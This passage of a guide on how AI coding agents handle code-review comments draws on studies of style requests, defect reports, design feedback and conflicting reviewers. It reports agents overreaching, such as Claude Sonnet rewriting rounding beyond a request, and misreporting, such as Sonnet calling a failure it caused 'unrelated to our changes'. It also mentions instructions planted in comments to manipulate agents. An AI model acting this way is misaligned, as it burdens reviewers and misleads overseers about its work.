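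Bellur and colleagues found that automated renaming was much more accurate when the system wrote down the scope of the change. Their system records a pattern, such as "join becomes query," and adds conditions, such as "except in public methods," when a developer rejects a proposed rename. With the model o4-mini, 11% of the proposed renames were correct when the system searched the project without feedback. That rose to 20% when a simulated developer accepted or rejected each proposal, and to 47% when the system also used the rejections to revise its written scope.

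For `amt`, the agent could edit only the lines that this pull request adds or changes, and tell the reviewer how many older uses remain. If the reviewer meant the whole codebase, they can extend the work with a one-line reply. If the agent edited the whole codebase first and the reviewer meant only this file, the reviewer would face dozens of unrelated edits, some in code that other people maintain.

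**"I'd drop the braces around one-line ifs."** The reviewer is stating a preference, and the project may already have a rule. An agent can't settle this kind of request from general knowledge of good style, because projects differ. Oliveira and colleagues point out that Google's Java style guide requires these braces, while the Linux kernel's guide says to omit them around single statements. They also found that a reviewer in one project asked the author to replace an `if` statement with a one-line conditional expression for readability, while a reviewer in another project asked for the reverse.

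If the project's guide requires the braces, the agent should leave them and draft a reply that cites the rule. Removing them would make the new code inconsistent with the rest, and the formatter might put them back. If the guide has no rule about them, the agent can remove them, because the edit is easy and the reviewer cares about it more than anyone else in the thread.

### Documentation comments that need an explanation

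A spelling correction and a request to explain a design both concern documentation, but only the first is mechanical. In *Comments on Comments*, Rao, Tsay and colleagues (2022) studied reviews of code comments, the notes programmers write in code for later readers. In a sample from popular Java and Python projects, 134 review comments concerned documentation, of which 70 sought clarification and only ten asked for a typo fix. The sample drew equally from three groups of different sizes, so these proportions are only a rough guide to documentation comments in general.

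In 34 of the 70 clarification comments, the reviewer supplied the explanation, often word for word. For example, one reviewer asked for a note on why some error-handling code was necessary and gave the reason. An agent can add such a note almost as safely as it can correct a typo, after checking that the explanation matches the code. In another 28, the reviewer asked the author to explain.

Suppose the checkout reviewer writes, "Add a comment saying why we round down." The agent could write "Rounds down to the nearest cent," but that describes what the code does, not why. The reason might be a tax rule, a limit set by the payment company or an old mistake. The agent could easily invent a convincing tax rule, and no test or linter would reject the comment. Later developers might then preserve the rounding because of a rule that doesn't exist.

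The agent should first look for the reason for the line in the user's instructions, the commit history and any linked discussion. If it wrote the line during this task, it may have a record of the reason, or a record that the choice was arbitrary. If it finds nothing, it should ask the user or the developer who wrote the line.

Corrections to existing notes need the same care. In Rao and colleagues' sample, seven comments pointed out inaccurate or ambiguous notes, and another six concerned notes that the new code had made out of date. When a note doesn't match the code, the agent has to find out which is wrong. If the note reads "codes expire at midnight" but the code expires them at noon, rewriting the note could document a bug as intended behavior.

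### Signs that a comment needs more than an exact edit

A comment may look like a small correction and still need more thought. The agent should stop treating it as an exact edit if any of these signs appears:

- **The edit changes what the program does.** One suggested change came with a warning that without it "your fix is buggy and will crash," followed by "please add test." Applying the code alone would leave half the request undone.
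- **The typo is in text that software reads.** A reviewer quoted by Oliveira and colleagues noticed that a file was called `ClangAnalzer.txt` while the code looked for `ClangAnalyzer.txt`. The agent could rename the file or copy the misspelling into the code, and the better choice depends on what else uses the file.
- **The reviewer offers alternatives.** One reviewer told Brown and Parnin that suggested changes were useful for proposing several options. Two suggestions for the same line are a choice for the author, so the agent shouldn't apply both in turn.
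- **Someone else objects.** A developer surveyed by Bouraffa and colleagues complained of "getting caught up in style wars." If a second reviewer asks the agent to reverse a style edit that the first one requested, the agent should leave the code as it is until they agree.
- **A check fails after the edit.** If the agent has to alter a test to make a rename or a formatting change pass, then the edit has affected something that the reviewer may not have considered.

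## Reported defects

A defect report is usually a clear request to correct something the program does wrong. But reviewers are sometimes mistaken, and an agent that understands the request can still do harm by "fixing" code that already worked.

The agent must therefore estimate two things. If it is 98% sure what the reviewer wants but only 70% sure that the fault exists, the chance that an edit is both wanted and needed is about 69%, far below the 91.7% threshold worked out earlier for a typical defect. But the agent can often find out whether the fault exists by running the program, without taking up anyone's time.

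A report can also be right about the symptom but wrong about the cause. A reviewer who writes "This crashes when the cart is empty because the discount is never set" may have seen the crash and guessed at the cause, so the agent should check the two separately.

### Models that follow a wrong diagnosis

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding models on 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. In one condition the model also received a correct diagnosis. In another it received a confident but wrong diagnosis, which named a real part of the program and a change to make there. The table shows how often the model's new version passed every test.

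| Model | With a correct diagnosis | With a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

Part of each gap arises because a correct diagnosis helps. But the three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) also solved fewer problems with a wrong diagnosis than with none. The models labeled most of the wrong diagnoses as wrong when Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked whether they were correct, so recognizing a bad instruction did not reliably stop a model from following it.

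The setup made it hard for the models to resist bad advice. They had to return code, so they could not reply that the reviewer was mistaken, and they ran with little or no reasoning. In a follow-up, models that had already made a program worse received a failing test and a new wrong diagnosis in each of up to five rounds. They were no more likely to depart from the diagnosis in the fifth round than in the first. Jaiswal and colleagues then stopped the bad advice and let the models repair the damaged programs. Most of the programs still failed after five more rounds, which suggests that an agent should undo a failed fix before it tries another.

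*When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) is more reassuring. It found that older models were generally robust to feedback that pointed in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved its solutions equally often after right and wrong feedback when the feedback was a sentence or a paragraph. Jaiswal and colleagues designed their diagnoses to mislead, which may explain much of the difference in results. Mistaken reviewers don't intend to mislead, but they too may name a specific line and change.

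Agents working in a real coding environment also make unnecessary changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor the same clean programs ten times in a row, without naming a target or a reason. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and some resumed editing after declaring the work finished. In a smaller test on one program, GPT-5.5 kept making unnecessary changes even when given more reasoning effort.

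Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding user, and they asked for refactoring, not repairs. But a false defect report puts the agent in a similar position, because somebody wants a change to code that needs none.

### Reproduce the fault before fixing it

An agent that relies on its own judgment may give way to a confident reviewer even when it has noticed the mistake. It can make the edit depend on a test result instead:

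1. **Restate the claim.** The agent writes one sentence that gives the input, what happens and what should happen. If the comment and the code don't reveal which input causes the trouble, the agent asks the reviewer for it.
2. **Turn the claim into a test.** The test should pass if the program behaves properly and fail if the reviewer is right. It should reach the code the way a real user would.
3. **Run the test on the current code.** This has to happen before any edit. If the test fails, the agent checks that it failed for the reported reason, because a test with a misspelled function name fails too.
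4. **Fix the fault only if the test fails.** The agent makes the smallest edit that works. If the test still fails afterward, the agent undoes the edit and starts again from the original code.
5. **Rerun everything.** The new test should now pass, along with every test that passed before. If another test fails, the agent runs that test on the old code to see whether the edit caused the failure.
6. **If the fault does not appear, reply with the evidence.** The agent leaves the code alone, describes what it tried and asks for any detail it may have missed.

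A test that passes in step 3 doesn't prove the reviewer wrong. The fault may appear only with certain data, on another operating system or with an older version of a library. The reply should list the conditions the agent tried so that the reviewer can spot the missing one. If the reviewer supplies it, the agent goes back to step 1.

### One true report and one false one

In the checkout example, the agent restates the crash comment as "Applying a discount code to an empty cart causes an unhandled error." It then writes a test that opens the checkout with an empty cart, applies a code and checks that no unhandled error occurs. The test fails on the current code with a division by zero, on the line that divides the discount by the number of items. The agent now knows that the report is true and what causes the error.

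The agent knows from the failing test that the code needs a fix, but not which fix, because returning a discount of zero and refusing the empty cart would both make the test pass. Unless the project has a rule about empty carts, the agent still has to decide whether to ask or to make a guess and flag it.

Suppose a reviewer writes, "Off by one. Codes stop working on their last day, so this `<` should be `<=`." The line under the comment accepts a discount code if today's date is earlier than the stored expiry date, so the reviewer's reading looks plausible. The agent uses the shop's own admin function to create a code that is valid through June 30, sets the test's clock to noon on June 30 and applies the code. The checkout accepts it then and correctly rejects it on July 1.

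The explanation is in another file. When someone creates a code valid through June 30, the shop stores July 1, the first day the code no longer works. If the agent followed the comment, every code would work for a day too long. The agent leaves the line alone and drafts a reply: "A code valid through June 30 works on June 30 and fails on July 1, because we store the day after the last valid day. Did you see it fail early in another case?"

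If the agent had tested the report by skipping the admin function and writing June 30 directly into the expiry field, the code would have failed on June 30 and the report would have wrongly seemed true. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real comment that could lead to the same mistake. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, warned of a "critical" fault that would make a page load more results forever. The developer answered that the server reports whether there is another page and that loading stops when there isn't one. A test with a fake server that always reported another page would have reproduced a fault that the real server prevents.

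### When the repair breaks working code

Even a sound comment can lead to a worse program if the agent changes more than the comment requires. The AI company Imbue tested this in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) with a chain of three agents. The first attempted a programming task, the second reviewed the result, and the third, the fixer, acted on the comments. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, and the agents could not see the tests used for scoring.

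Review made no statistically significant difference to the average score, and scores stayed the same in more than 70% of trials. Some programs improved. For example, in one task the first agent's code passed 22 of 23 tests, and every version of the fixer got it to pass all 23.

To look for damage, Imbue took 15 tasks that the first agent had already solved completely. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, asking for more tests in six and pointing to logic errors or possible runtime failures in the other two. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 programs was worse. This shows that damage happens, but one case out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

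Imbue describes one regression in detail. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colors, and the reviewer asked only for tests. The fixer, the weaker Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed. Sonnet said the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and finished. Running that test on the code from before Sonnet's edit, as in step 5 above, would have shown that the edit caused the failure.

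The strength of the fixer made a clear difference to how much code it changed. Imbue gave each model either the reviewer's full comments or short summaries and counted the lines changed in 64 trials:

| Fixer | Average with summaries | Average with full comments | Largest change with full comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 9 lines | 11 lines | 58 lines |
| Claude Sonnet | 19 lines | 46 lines | 343 lines |

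In one task, Sonnet changed four lines in response to summaries, and the program still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full comments, it restructured code in eight files, and the program passed only eight tests. Imbue suggests that the longer analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong.

Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues identified. When Imbue instead allowed it to skip issues it wasn't confident it could fix, Sonnet's worst regressions disappeared, while Opus behaved much as before. The exact wording mattered little as long as the fixer had permission to leave issues unfixed, which teams don't give an agent when they tell it to "address all review comments".

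The reviewers' comments in these examples were mostly sound, so the experiment measures overreach, not whether an agent acts on false reports. An agent that responds to an automated reviewer risks both.

### How often AI reviewers' reports are wrong

Agents increasingly receive comments from other AI systems. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, or 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. In most of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The quarterly number of these pull requests rose from under 100 at the start of 2025 to more than 80,000 by the third quarter. They did not measure whether the comments were correct.

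The closest evidence on correctness comes from developers' replies. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that a developer had answered, about three-quarters of them on how the program functions. Developers accepted 36.4%, passed 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. They gave these reasons for the rejections:

| Reason | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| The reported problem did not exist | 43.3% |
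| The developer had accepted the weakness on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred the existing code | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it or was doing so | 4.7% |

By this count, about 24% of answered comments reported a problem that did not exist. The true share for CodeRabbit could be quite different, because developers answered fewer than one in ten of its comments. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who may simply make the change. A language model also sorted most of the replies, and it was instructed to count any reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or consulted a colleague. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years of data, so current versions are probably better.

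In 43.4% of the false reports, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was commenting on, and in another 10.3% it had missed code in a different file. Running the program would expose many of these mistakes, so the reports are worth testing. But 43.0% of the false reports came from not knowing how the system was meant to work, which a test can't reveal if nobody wrote it down.

Predicting rejections from a comment's text is a poor substitute for a test. Lin and colleagues' best model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76%, while a program that always predicted rejection would score around 70%.

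Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 bot comments on agents' pull requests. Comments tended to be less relevant on pull requests where the bots left more of them, although the relationship was weak. A long list of findings is therefore no reason to check each one less carefully.

### Why a resolution rate is not a correctness rate

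Vendors and researchers often judge AI reviewers by how many of their comments people resolve. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 54,700 comments by three agents and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

*What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a different test on 4,000 comments by an in-house AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian, counting a comment as resolved if a later commit changed the line it was attached to. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a third test, in which a language model judged whether developers had addressed each comment.

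The results by type depend on the definition:

| Study | What it counted | Comments on defects | Other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked the thread resolved or said the problem was fixed | 67% | 74% |
| Goldman and colleagues | A later commit changed the line | 42% | Readability 43%, maintainability 36%, design 29% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.5% | 35.8% |

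These figures do not measure what share of comments were correct. A developer can follow bad advice, a line can change for reasons unrelated to the comment, and a thread can be marked as resolved without a repair. A comment in an unresolved thread may also have been correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads. In 114 of them, the developer accepted the comment without closing the thread. Another 112 concerned deliberate design decisions, and only 67 concerned incorrect suggestions.

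Developers accepted CodeRabbit's comments on defects and its other comments at almost the same rate, but they rejected them for different reasons. They dismissed 35.1% of the defect comments as invalid (false, redundant or out of scope), compared with 25.1% of the others. They were more likely to reject the other comments because they preferred the existing code. An agent that used acceptance rates to judge whether comments were correct would trust both groups equally.

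Cynthia and colleagues found that people acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code and 64.6% of those that didn't. Some of that gap may arise because AI reviewers write out a fix when the problem is simple. But replacement code also makes a comment easier to accept, even when the comment is wrong.

Usefulness ratings have a similar weakness. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) ran AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that each contained a known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although language models judged 78% of its comments useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects. An agent should therefore not treat an AI reviewer's silence after a repair as confirmation that the repair worked.

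Resolution rates will become even less informative as agents take over replying to comments, because an agent that applied every comment would give its reviewer a perfect resolution rate even if some of the reported defects were false.

### Faults that no test settles

Some reports can't be settled by running code, often because nobody has specified the right behavior. If a reviewer writes, "With two codes, the shopper should get the larger discount," the agent can show that the checkout applies the first code entered, but whether that is a defect depends on what the shop promises its customers. A failing test for the larger discount wouldn't prove a defect, because the agent would have written the test to match the reviewer's opinion.

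Reviewers often can't tell from the code what the team intended, so the agent should look for a rule in the user's instructions, the documentation and the existing tests, then ask the user if it finds none. Cynthia and colleagues quote a case in which an AI reviewer reported that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was "desired behaviour."

A race condition is a fault that depends on the order of two nearly simultaneous events. For example, two shoppers might redeem the last available discount code at the same moment and both get the discount. If the fault appears once in 1,000 attempts, a test repeated 1,000 times will still miss it 37% of the time. A failed test would confirm the report, but a passing test is only weak evidence against it.

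The agent can sometimes force the requests into the order that causes the fault. It pauses the first request after that request has checked that a code is available but before it marks the code as used, then lets the second request through. If both succeed, the fault is real and the test will catch it every time. If the agent can't control the timing, it has to reason from the code, and it should say in its reply that no test supports its conclusion. People also seem to find these reports hard to judge. Developers passed 12.2% of CodeRabbit's comments about timing to colleagues, the highest share for any type Lin et al. counted, and rejected 31.6% as invalid.

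A test can settle part of a security report. If a reviewer writes, "Someone could guess these codes," the agent can check whether the checkout blocks a visitor after 100 wrong guesses. If it doesn't, that attack is possible. Even if the checkout does block the visitor, another attack may work, such as spreading the guesses over many accounts. The user or the team's security staff must decide how much protection the codes need, which depends on what they are worth and who might want them.

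A developer's rejection also doesn't settle whether such a report is correct. CodeRabbit once warned that putting a user's Slack ID in a field called `state` was a security risk, and the developer replied that the program would need the ID later. Lin and colleagues give this as an example of a false report, but the reply explains only why the ID was there and doesn't address whether putting it there was safe.

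When the agent can't settle a security report, it should leave the thread open and pass its findings to the user. It should do so privately if it has found a working attack, because a reply on a public pull request would show everyone how to carry it out.

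## Design comments and conflicting instructions

Design comments are the least suitable for an agent to act on without asking, because tests can't settle them. An agent can test whether an empty cart crashes the checkout, but not whether a function belongs in another module. A one-sentence comment may allow several different rewrites, and the reviewer's reasons often lie outside the diff (the view of added and removed lines). If the agent picks the wrong rewrite, the reviewer may have to read a large change that nobody requested before rejecting it.

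*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the core of the Linux operating system that had to erase a large block of memory so that no old data leaked out. Two existing functions could do it. One is designed for speed, while the other pauses regularly so that other work can run. The better choice depends on the size of the block, the type of processor and the kernel's settings. A test that checks whether the memory is empty would pass with either function.

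### Three ways to move one function

In the checkout example, the reviewer wrote "This belongs in another module" on the code that checks whether a discount has expired. Suppose the agent already knows that the reviewer means the promotions module. It could still do any of the following:

1. **Move the function.** The code stays the same, and the checkout calls it from its new location.
2. **Move the decision.** The checkout hands over a discount code and gets back yes or no, without handling any dates itself.
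3. **Gather the rules.** The agent moves every rule about discounts, such as minimum spend and one use per shopper, into the promotions module along with expiry.

Shoppers would notice no difference, and the existing tests should pass in all three cases once the agent updates any that refer to the old location. The table gives illustrative figures for the minutes people would lose if the agent built one version and the reviewer wanted another.

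| What the agent builds | Reviewer wanted the function moved | Reviewer wanted the decision moved | Reviewer wanted the rules gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the function | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Move the decision | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Gather the rules | 240 | 200 | 0 |

An edit that does too little is easier to correct than one that does too much. If the agent moves only the function and the reviewer wanted more, most of the edit is still useful. But if it gathers all the rules when the reviewer wanted one function moved, someone has to read several hundred lines and work out which to keep.

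If the agent puts the chances of the three readings at 50%, 30% and 20%, moving the function loses six minutes on average, moving the decision loses 38, and gathering the rules loses 180. Asking a question that takes five minutes is slightly better than moving the function, provided the answer settles which reading is right. If the reviewer is away and the team would lose 35 minutes waiting, moving the function is better.

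Even if the agent is 80% sure that the reviewer wants all the rules gathered, with the other 20% split evenly among the other readings, starting to gather them loses 44 minutes on average, while moving the function loses 13. This fits with the earlier estimate that an agent should be about 99% sure before starting a redesign that could waste a working day, and with Anthropic's rule that Claude should ask about anything architecturally significant.

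### How often reviewers discuss design, and how it ends

For *An Empirical Study of Design Discussions in Code Review* (2018), El Zanaty, Hirao and colleagues labeled 2,817 comments from 220 reviews in two parts of OpenStack, Nova and Neutron. Design accounted for 9% of comments in Nova and 14% in Neutron. In 73% of the design comments, the reviewer also suggested a remedy, but a remedy may be too vague for an agent to act on without asking. For example, "this belongs in another module" suggests moving the code without naming the module.

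Zhou and colleagues found design choices in a much larger share of Linux reviews. They sampled 600 review threads about memory management and used language models to extract and label the decisions. About 60% of the threads involved at least one choice between plausible alternatives. The two results are compatible because reviews in the OpenStack sample averaged about 13 comments, enough for at least one to concern design. Zhou and colleagues also counted fairly small choices, such as the one between the two memory functions.

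El Zanaty and colleagues found that developers abandoned changes with design feedback significantly more often than changes without it. They used software to find the design comments among 2.5 million comments, but 34% to 41% of those it picked out were about something else, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (2022) compared 5,505 OpenStack reviews of refactoring with other reviews and found that the refactoring reviews took significantly longer and led to more discussion. An agent that adds a redesign to a discount feature is likely to cause some of that extra work.

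The evidence on agents' pull requests looks worse, partly because of the method. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, read 60 of them and assigned each one the main factor behind its outcome. All ten attributed to design disagreement went unmerged, while 30 of the 32 in which reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent responded to it were successful. A design dispute that the agent resolved would probably have counted as concrete feedback, so the ten failures don't show that such disputes can't be resolved.

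Nachuma and Zibran also analyzed 33,596 agent pull requests statistically. Larger changes were less likely to merge, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. Pull requests were also less likely to merge if someone overwrote their branch history during review (a force push). An agent responding to a design comment should therefore add a new commit, so the reviewer can see what changed since the last reading. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also found that unmerged agent pull requests tended to be larger and touch more files, and it lists unwanted features among the reasons for rejection.

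### What people tell agents when they step in

People often step in to tell an agent something about the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes a study in which Khelifi and colleagues classified most interventions in agents' pull requests as "guidance," which includes enforcing a project's conventions and explaining its context.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot opened after being assigned an issue. In 42% of them, a person gave Copilot further instructions after its first attempt, with a median of two rounds. The researchers read 20 pull requests closely and counted 36 interventions. The two most common kinds, with eight each, were suggesting a different design or implementation and supplying requirements missing from the original issue. In six others, the person pointed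 out that Copilot had misunderstood the task or left it unfinished.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found less intervention. Reviewers gave feedback or added commits in only 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests inspected. These interventions commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the repository's conventions, not the code's main purpose. Of 353 rejected pull requests, only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. An agent therefore can't assume that a rejected pull request had a bad design.

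Farrag measured how often reviewers point to existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had documented a function, and the reviewer replied that another version, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched, was "the more common pattern." Farrag's software flagged 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests as naming something outside the change. It missed about 41% of such references, and about 18% of those it reported were wrong, so the true share is probably closer to 9%. That estimate still excludes comments that name nothing specific, such as "This belongs in another module." Reviewers of people's pull requests also point outside the change, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two kinds of pull request.

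Some of the missing context is at least in the repository, where an agent can look for it before asking anyone.

### Moves between guessing and asking

The easiest move is to search for a precedent. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) compared 27,736 OpenStack changes before and after review and found that their coding patterns became more like those of changes the project had already accepted. The study measured repeated code patterns, not module layout, but an agent can look for both. If the check for one use per shopper is already a plain function in the promotions module, the reviewer probably wants the expiry check moved there in the same form.

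Past discussions can also help. In about 34% of the Linux threads, Zhou and colleagues found a problem that an earlier thread had addressed. They consider this an underestimate, because the models compared each decision with only the eight most similar earlier ones. An old answer may no longer apply, so they recommend treating it as a hypothesis to check against the current code. For example, the agent might find that the team put the shopper check in promotions two years ago and has since been moving such checks out.

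Finding the relevant discussion is hard. Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could identify 79 design trade-offs that human reviewers had raised about Linux changes. The agent OpenCode scored 0.173 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and 0.184 when it could also search old review emails by keyword. The DesignLore system scored 0.259. It extracts past decisions with their alternatives and reasons, files them by the kind of code that prompted them, and checks each possible concern against the current code.

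DesignLore still found only about 41% of the trade-offs, counting partial matches as half. An agent answering a comment has an easier task, because the reviewer has already pointed to the problem. But given these scores, an agent may not realize that a comment leaves a design choice open.

If the search doesn't settle the matter, the agent can propose a short plan. For the expiry check, it could write, "I'd move `is_expired` to promotions unchanged and update the one place that calls it. Nothing else changes." The last sentence lets a reviewer who wanted more see that the plan falls short. If the plan were only "refactor expiry handling", it would be as vague as the comment.

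The agent can instead make one small, reversible part of the change, preferably one that most readings of the comment require. Moving the function is a good choice because the two larger versions also need the expiry code in the promotions module. The agent should put the move in its own commit and say what it has left undone. This doesn't work if the promotions module belongs to a maintainer who hasn't agreed to the move, or if the reviewer might have meant a different module.

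The agent's remaining option is to ask one question that names the choices: "Should promotions just hold this function, or should it decide whether a code is valid? I'd do the first here and leave the second for a separate pull request." The reviewer can answer in a word, whereas an open question such as "Could you clarify?" leaves them to work out what the agent didn't understand. A busy reviewer may pick the closest option even if none is right, so the agent should say that "neither" is an acceptable answer and explain what each option would change.

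### Whether a draft is the best question

Some developers would have the agent write a draft right away instead of proposing a plan or asking a question. A draft can take an agent only minutes, may be easier for a reviewer to judge than a description, and can expose problems that aren't visible in a plan. Sohail and colleagues found developers using Copilot this way, assigning it the same issue several times and getting a new pull request each time. Copilot also needed fewer steps for corrections than for first attempts, averaging about 20 after the first human intervention, compared with 41 before.

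Their examples also show how drafts can fail. In one, Copilot edited 14 files, and the developer closed the pull request without comment and later fixed the issue by editing two files. In another, the developer spent nine rounds explaining how the program should store its data, then closed the pull request and assigned the issue again. The second attempt merged after six more rounds. A third developer asked Copilot to use the name "File" instead of "FileObject." Copilot repeated the mistake in two later attempts, the second after the developer had changed the issue's title to make the name clear.

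Sohail and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different patterns, so the cases don't show how often drafts fail. The researchers also didn't test whether a plan would have worked better. But the argument for drafts is that an agent can produce them with little effort, which leaves out the reviewer's time. At Meta, showing reviewers automatically generated patches made reviews take longer, even though nobody had to accept the patches.

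A draft probably works best when the reviewer can judge it at a glance, as with a new name or the layout of a page. A plan is better when the choice is about which part of the system should do what, because the reviewer would otherwise have to infer the design from hundreds of lines of code. If the agent drafts a larger change, it should use a separate pull request. The agent should also say in the draft which alternative it rejected, or the reviewer may think the decision is final.

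### When the reviewer contradicts the user

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that 88.7% of agent pull requests involved a single human. A user and a separate reviewer can therefore disagree in only a minority of cases, though larger projects have more such cases.

However, the agent can't assume that a commenter is its user. Farrag estimates that the people who delegated the work wrote 62% to 82% of reviewers' comments on Copilot's pull requests, but about 1% on Claude Code's. These figures leave out comments by a pull request's author, so they miss Claude Code users who open the agent's pull requests under their own accounts, as developers often do.

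Suppose the user told the agent, "Keep the discount code in the checkout, because another team is rewriting promotions this month." The reviewer then asks for the expiry check to move to promotions. The agent shouldn't follow the reviewer just because that instruction is newer. It should:

1. **Check whether the conflict is real.** If the user had said only "keep the change small," moving ten lines might satisfy both people.
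2. **Leave the disputed code alone.** The agent can keep working on comments that don't depend on it.
3. **Tell the user what each person wants.** It should include the reviewer's reasons and say what each choice would involve. If the reviewer mentions that the rewrite finished last week, the user needs to know that, but the decision is still the user's.
4. **Let the user decide what to tell the reviewer.** The user's instructions may be private, and the reviewer may not know about the other team's plans.

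GitHub takes a similar view of Copilot's pull requests. Other people can leave feedback, but the user gets "the final say" on what changes Copilot implements, according to GitHub's announcement of the rule on mentions. In repositories that require approvals, the user doesn't get the final say on merging, because GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. The user can tell the agent to keep the expiry check where it is, but the reviewer can still refuse to approve the result.

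### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose a second reviewer writes, "Keep this in the checkout. Promotions shouldn't know about carts." *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examines disagreement in 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers there score each version of a change, and 15% to 37% of the versions studied received both positive and negative scores. Reviewers can give opposite scores without giving contradictory instructions, so an agent would probably face direct contradictions less often than these figures suggest.

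Projects eventually accepted most changes that reviewers disagreed on, including 71% of those with equally strong positive and negative scores. Changes accepted after a disagreement involved one or two more reviewers than changes without disagreement. The outcome didn't always follow the majority, so an agent shouldn't settle a disagreement by counting votes.

In one Qt review, the first reviewer fully approved a change and the second blocked it because its scope was too narrow. The two argued for five days without agreeing. The author never joined the discussion, abandoned the change a month later and submitted nothing more to that project. An agent that silently waits for its reviewers to agree could also leave its user with a change that never gets merged.

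The agent should stop editing the disputed lines, summarize both positions for the user and ask who decides. If one reviewer maintains the promotions module, the agent should include that in the summary. The agent shouldn't build the first reviewer's version and then replace it with the second's, because each reviewer would have to review code that the other has already rejected.

More edits may not save a disputed change. Hirao and colleagues found that, among abandoned changes, strongly disputed ones more often failed for reasons outside the code, typically release schedules or someone else working on the same problem.

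### When the commenter has no standing

A commenter who can't direct the agent may still be right. If a stranger writes, "Promotions already imports the checkout, so this move would make them depend on each other," the agent can check the claim in the code and tell the user what it finds. But it shouldn't abandon or redesign the move on the stranger's instruction.

OpenWrt, a project that makes software for internet routers, checks a commenter's role before an agent starts, much as Copilot does. Its workflow file *Claude Code Review* starts Claude when a comment on a pull request contains "/claude" and GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, member or collaborator.

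Such checks establish who may start the agent, but not who may make a particular design decision. The design of the expiry check, for example, may be up to the maintainer of the promotions module. Comments can also contain instructions planted to manipulate an agent, so no comment should be able to expand the agent's permissions.

### When a reply could start something

An agent that decides not to edit may still trigger work by replying. According to GitHub (2026), a comment can trigger a Copilot automation that creates follow-up issues for refactoring. In Anthropic's code review product, commenting "@claude review" requests a review, and "@claude review always" also requests one after every later push.

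OpenWrt's workflow looks for "/claude" anywhere in a comment, so quoting another person's command could start a run. Its check on the commenter might not prevent this, because if the agent posts from a project member's account, GitHub labels the comment as coming from a member.

Before replying, the agent can search the repository's workflow files for text that triggers automation, then remove that text from its draft, describing any command instead of quoting it. The search may miss some triggers, because teams set up Copilot automations through GitHub's website. The user should tell the agent about any that matter, especially those that deploy software or spend money. If the agent can't rule out such a trigger, it should give the draft to the user instead of posting it.

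## Questions

In the checkout example, the reviewer wrote "Why delete this?" beside a deleted line that rounded prices to the nearest cent. The reviewer may want the reason, the line back, or the line back only if the reason is poor. If the agent restores the line when the reviewer only wanted the reason, the reviewer has an extra edit to check and still no answer. If the agent explains when the reviewer wanted the line back, the reviewer has to write a second comment.

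### What reviewers use questions for

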